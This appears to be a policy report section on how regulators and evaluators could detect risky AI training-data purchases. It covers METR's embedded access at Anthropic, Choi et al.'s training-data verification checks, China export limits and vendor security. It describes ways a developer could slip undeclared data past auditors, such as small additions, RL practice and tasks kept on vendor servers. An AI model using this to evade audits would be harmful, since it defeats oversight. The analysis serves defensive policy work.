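Anthropic has voluntarily started giving independent researchers from METR access to its internal tools and staff. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

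It isn't clear that the evaluators look at training data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators "deep access" instead. That access could include vendor contracts and the tasks themselves, but METR is known to have used mostly other kinds of evidence, and purchased data is not listed for either of two assessments it published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from early 2026, relied on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used models. For the assessment METR published in November, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and about fifteen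 interviews.

METR may still have seen traces of it. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic showed METR a breakdown of its training compute by domain. A similar breakdown from the hypothetical developer would have shown about two-thirds of the compute going to laboratory biology, and an evaluator would surely have asked why.

Suppose an evaluator got permission to read a random sample of the tasks. If 5% of the tasks dealt with dangerous pathogens, a sample of 100 would miss them all only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). If one in a thousand did, the same sample would miss them all about 90% of the time. At that rate, the evaluator would have to read about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. METR's staff spent about 1,100 hours on its whole autumn assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. A model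 could sort the tasks first, but someone would have to check its sorting.

The public might learn very little of what an evaluator found. The redactions that removed most of METR's key evidence in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR says that some are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. A list of purchased tasks fits Anthropic's description of such information well. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A law could reduce the problem by requiring that the unredacted version be sent to a government agency, though that too is only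 a possible design.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR also has a small staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement with banking, but bank examiners work for a government, and a bank can't dismiss them.

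Legislation could deal with part of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the company, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from picking the most lenient one. The framework also includes civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. To be useful for auditing data, such a law would have to give evaluators an explicit right to see contracts, task collections and payroll records for in-house experts.

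Even then, it would not have revealed the biology purchase. These proposals are for frontier developers, and the invented developer would probably not count as one at 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Extending them to every company of its size would need far more evaluators than METR has, and even one of the proposals would be a heavy burden for a ten-person start-up. A frontier company that wanted to keep its data private could leave the tasks on a vendor's servers and train its model there, unless the law gave evaluators access to those servers too.

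### Testing a model against its declared data

Reports and inspections depend on the developer producing the right files. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers usually made general claims about their data that nobody could verify, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how an auditor might check whether a model was trained on the data its developer declared.

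The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The auditor then runs three checks.

In one check, the developer runs the dataset through a hash function before training. The function turns any file into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The fingerprint determines both the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it reads the data. This makes it hard to invent an innocent dataset afterwards, because that dataset would have produced different starting parameters and a different order.

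Another check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the auditor calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d at checkpoint W

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 at two successive checkpoints, and the loss on one passage is 3.0 at the first and 2.9 at the second. Memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the model read the passage in between. One passage is weak evidence, so the auditor averages over many. If memorisation doesn't rise at the point where the developer claims to have used a batch of data, the developer probably skipped the batch or made up the checkpoint.

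Finally, the auditor repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting parameters with the developer's checkpoints. The two never match exactly, because of small differences in how chips calculate, but undeclared data makes the gap much larger than normal.

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of text. When they secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the parameters changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining that stretch confirmed the addition. The memorisation check couldn't detect the added code because an auditor can't test for undeclared passages. The check did reliably detect missing data, even when the developer had skipped only a small part.

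The first two checks use about 1.3% of the original training compute if the auditor samples 1% of the data. For the invented developer's 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, that would be about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $22,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Repeating parts of the training would take more compute, and the auditor would need hardware similar to the developer's.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning because it requires the developer to fix the dataset in advance, and a model in an RL environment learns from attempts it makes during training. The auditor could verify the 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text but not the practice on the biology tasks, which used two-thirds of the compute. At most, the auditor would notice that the released model was very different from the last checkpoint they could verify, and ask what had happened in between.

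Demonstrations would be easier to test but also easy to hide. If the developer had bought 200,000 written demonstrations and mixed them evenly into pre-training, they would make up 0.025% of the tokens. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments made up a 200 times larger share of the stretch of training that contained it. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions, that cleverly chosen training settings might mask larger ones, and that they can't prove the method is secure.

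The auditor also has to see everything, including the parameters. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public trust to license training data and considered how the trust might confirm that a developer had used no other dataset. It predicted that developers would hesitate to hand over such records for commercial reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust. Outside the cluster, the developer would disclose only fingerprints of the files.

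Vendors could use fingerprints too, though this would need testing. A vendor would register the fingerprint of each dataset it delivered, and after an accident an investigator could check whether a file found at the developer was the one the vendor had sold. Changing one comma in the file would make the comparison fail, so fingerprints would do more to help honest companies prove what they had used than to expose dishonest ones.

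For small developers, the main burden would be keeping checkpoints and exact records. Open research projects already do much of this. EleutherAI, for example, published the exact data order for its Pythia models, which allowed Choi and colleagues to test their method on them. Verification gives no country an advantage, and Choi and colleagues say that governments that don't trust each other's claims about military AI could use it.

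### Restricting sales to China

Dagher's proposal instead aims to stop American vendors from supplying Chinese developers. It would leave American developers free to buy what they like.

One proposal builds on the Data Security Program, Justice Department rules that grew out of an executive order President Biden signed in February 2024. The order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Under the rules, a company that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese buyer can face civil and criminal penalties. But the rules exclude data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets. Training data such as a simulated office or a rubric for a biology task usually doesn't relate to an individual, so the rules don't stop a vendor from selling it to a Chinese buyer.

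Dagher would close this gap in several steps:

1. The president declares the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency.
2. The Justice Department lists the services, such as expert-written reasoning and RL environments, and the Chinese developers covered.
3. Vendors may not sell those services to a listed developer.
4. For every other buyer, the vendor must find out who owns the company and what it will train with the data, and is liable if it ignores obvious warning signs.

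Whistleblowers would help with enforcement. An existing law pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties in IEEPA cases from a $300 million fund, so a whistleblower would receive $2 million to $6 million on a $20 million penalty. Dagher expects this to work well in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors. But contractors usually know the customer only as "the client", so useful tips would have to come from the vendors' sales staff and project managers.

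The plan has two legal problems. A rubric is writing, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from selling what they write. The Berman Amendment, an exception within IEEPA, also protects trade in "informational materials" from direct regulation. Dagher therefore proposes regulating a service, meaning work that a vendor does to a customer's specification, and exempting datasets and environments open to the general public. Current rules on personal data use the same distinction.

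That might satisfy a court, but it would also show vendors how to adapt. Some already use what they learn on custom projects to make standard datasets for several buyers. A vendor could write a general biology collection, offer it to anyone who pays, and argue that it had sold a product rather than a service. If the Justice Department treated such collections as services too, the constitutional argument would be harder to win. Chinese developers could also turn to vendors in other countries or rely more on distillation.

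The exemption for open datasets protects most academic researchers. Small vendors would have to investigate who owns each customer, and might turn away foreign start-ups they couldn't check.

If the invented developer were an American company, it would have broken no rule by buying the biology tasks. Under the fourth step, the vendor should have asked what the tasks were for, so investigators could have found the answer in its files. But Dagher doesn't propose sending these answers to a safety regulator. The plan could keep a dangerous collection away from a listed Chinese lab while allowing an equally careless American one to buy it.

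Political interest in US sales of AI data to China has grown. In October, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered a report that treats these sales as a risk to national security and American technological leadership. Dagher writes that the White House spent the summer considering a ban on business use of Chinese models, and that Congress stepped up its investigations of American companies that use them. Dagher's measures would instead restrict American data sales to China.

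China may be the first to limit data exports. Dagher cites reports that the Chinese commerce ministry is discussing limits with the developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but does not give the terms. American developers would probably lose little, because their own data industry is much more developed than China's. But if the limits covered openly released datasets, researchers everywhere would lose material that Chinese companies now share, such as Xiaomi's environments.

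### Security help for vendors

Export rules can't prevent data theft. After the breach at Mercor, Kannegieter argued that the federal government should help protect data companies whose work matters to the national interest. It would warn them about particular threats, test their defences and help them respond to attacks. The National Security Agency already offers cybersecurity services to defence contractors, and an FBI programme assesses private firms' vulnerability to espionage.

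Kannegieter's reasoning is partly economic, since developers have less reason to commission new datasets if hackers can pass existing ones to companies that never paid for them. The help would probably go to the largest vendors, because small ones are less likely to qualify as nationally important. Attackers could then find easier targets among the dozens of newer companies that sell to the same labs.

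This proposal would cost developers almost nothing and would reveal nothing about their purchases. It would still improve safety somewhat, because a stolen set of tasks on pathogens is dangerous whoever ends up with it. In return, the government could, for example, ask every vendor it helps for confidential reports on orders in biology and cybersecurity. Kannegieter doesn't suggest this, but vendors might accept it more readily than a legal duty that offers them nothing in return.

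### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Would it have revealed the $200 million purchase? | Cost to small developers and researchers | Likely way around it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by vendors and developers | Yes | Low above a $1 million floor | In-house work, split orders, foreign vendors | Safety |
| Customer checks alone | Only in the vendor's files | Low for buyers, moderate for small vendors | False account of the purpose | Either |
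| Trigger based on expert hours | Yes, and it would add safety duties | Low at a million hours, high at 5,000 | Model-drafted tasks with brief expert approval | Safety |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably not, because the developer is below the frontier | High if extended to them | Tasks kept on a vendor's servers | Safety |
| Verification of training data | No, though it might raise suspicion | Moderate record-keeping | Practice instead of demonstrations, small additions | Safety and treaties |
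| Extended Data Security Program | No, for an American buyer | Low for researchers, moderate for small vendors | Standard products, foreign vendors, distillation | Competition |
| Chinese limits on data exports | No | Possible loss of open datasets | Depends on the terms | Competition |
| Security help for vendors | No | Almost none | Attacks on vendors outside the scheme | Mostly competition |

The answers in the second column depend on the developer having used an outside vendor. If it had instead employed 800 biologists for a year, which would supply the same 1.6 million hours, there would have been no sale and no vendor to report it. The regulator's only regular source would then be the developer's own report or a notice under the hours trigger, and both rely on the developer to count honestly. An evaluator could check the count against payroll and the stored tasks in a few weeks. Occasional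 inspections like this would suit a company below the frontier much better than six permanent desks for evaluators, but the regulator would still need the reports to know which companies to visit.
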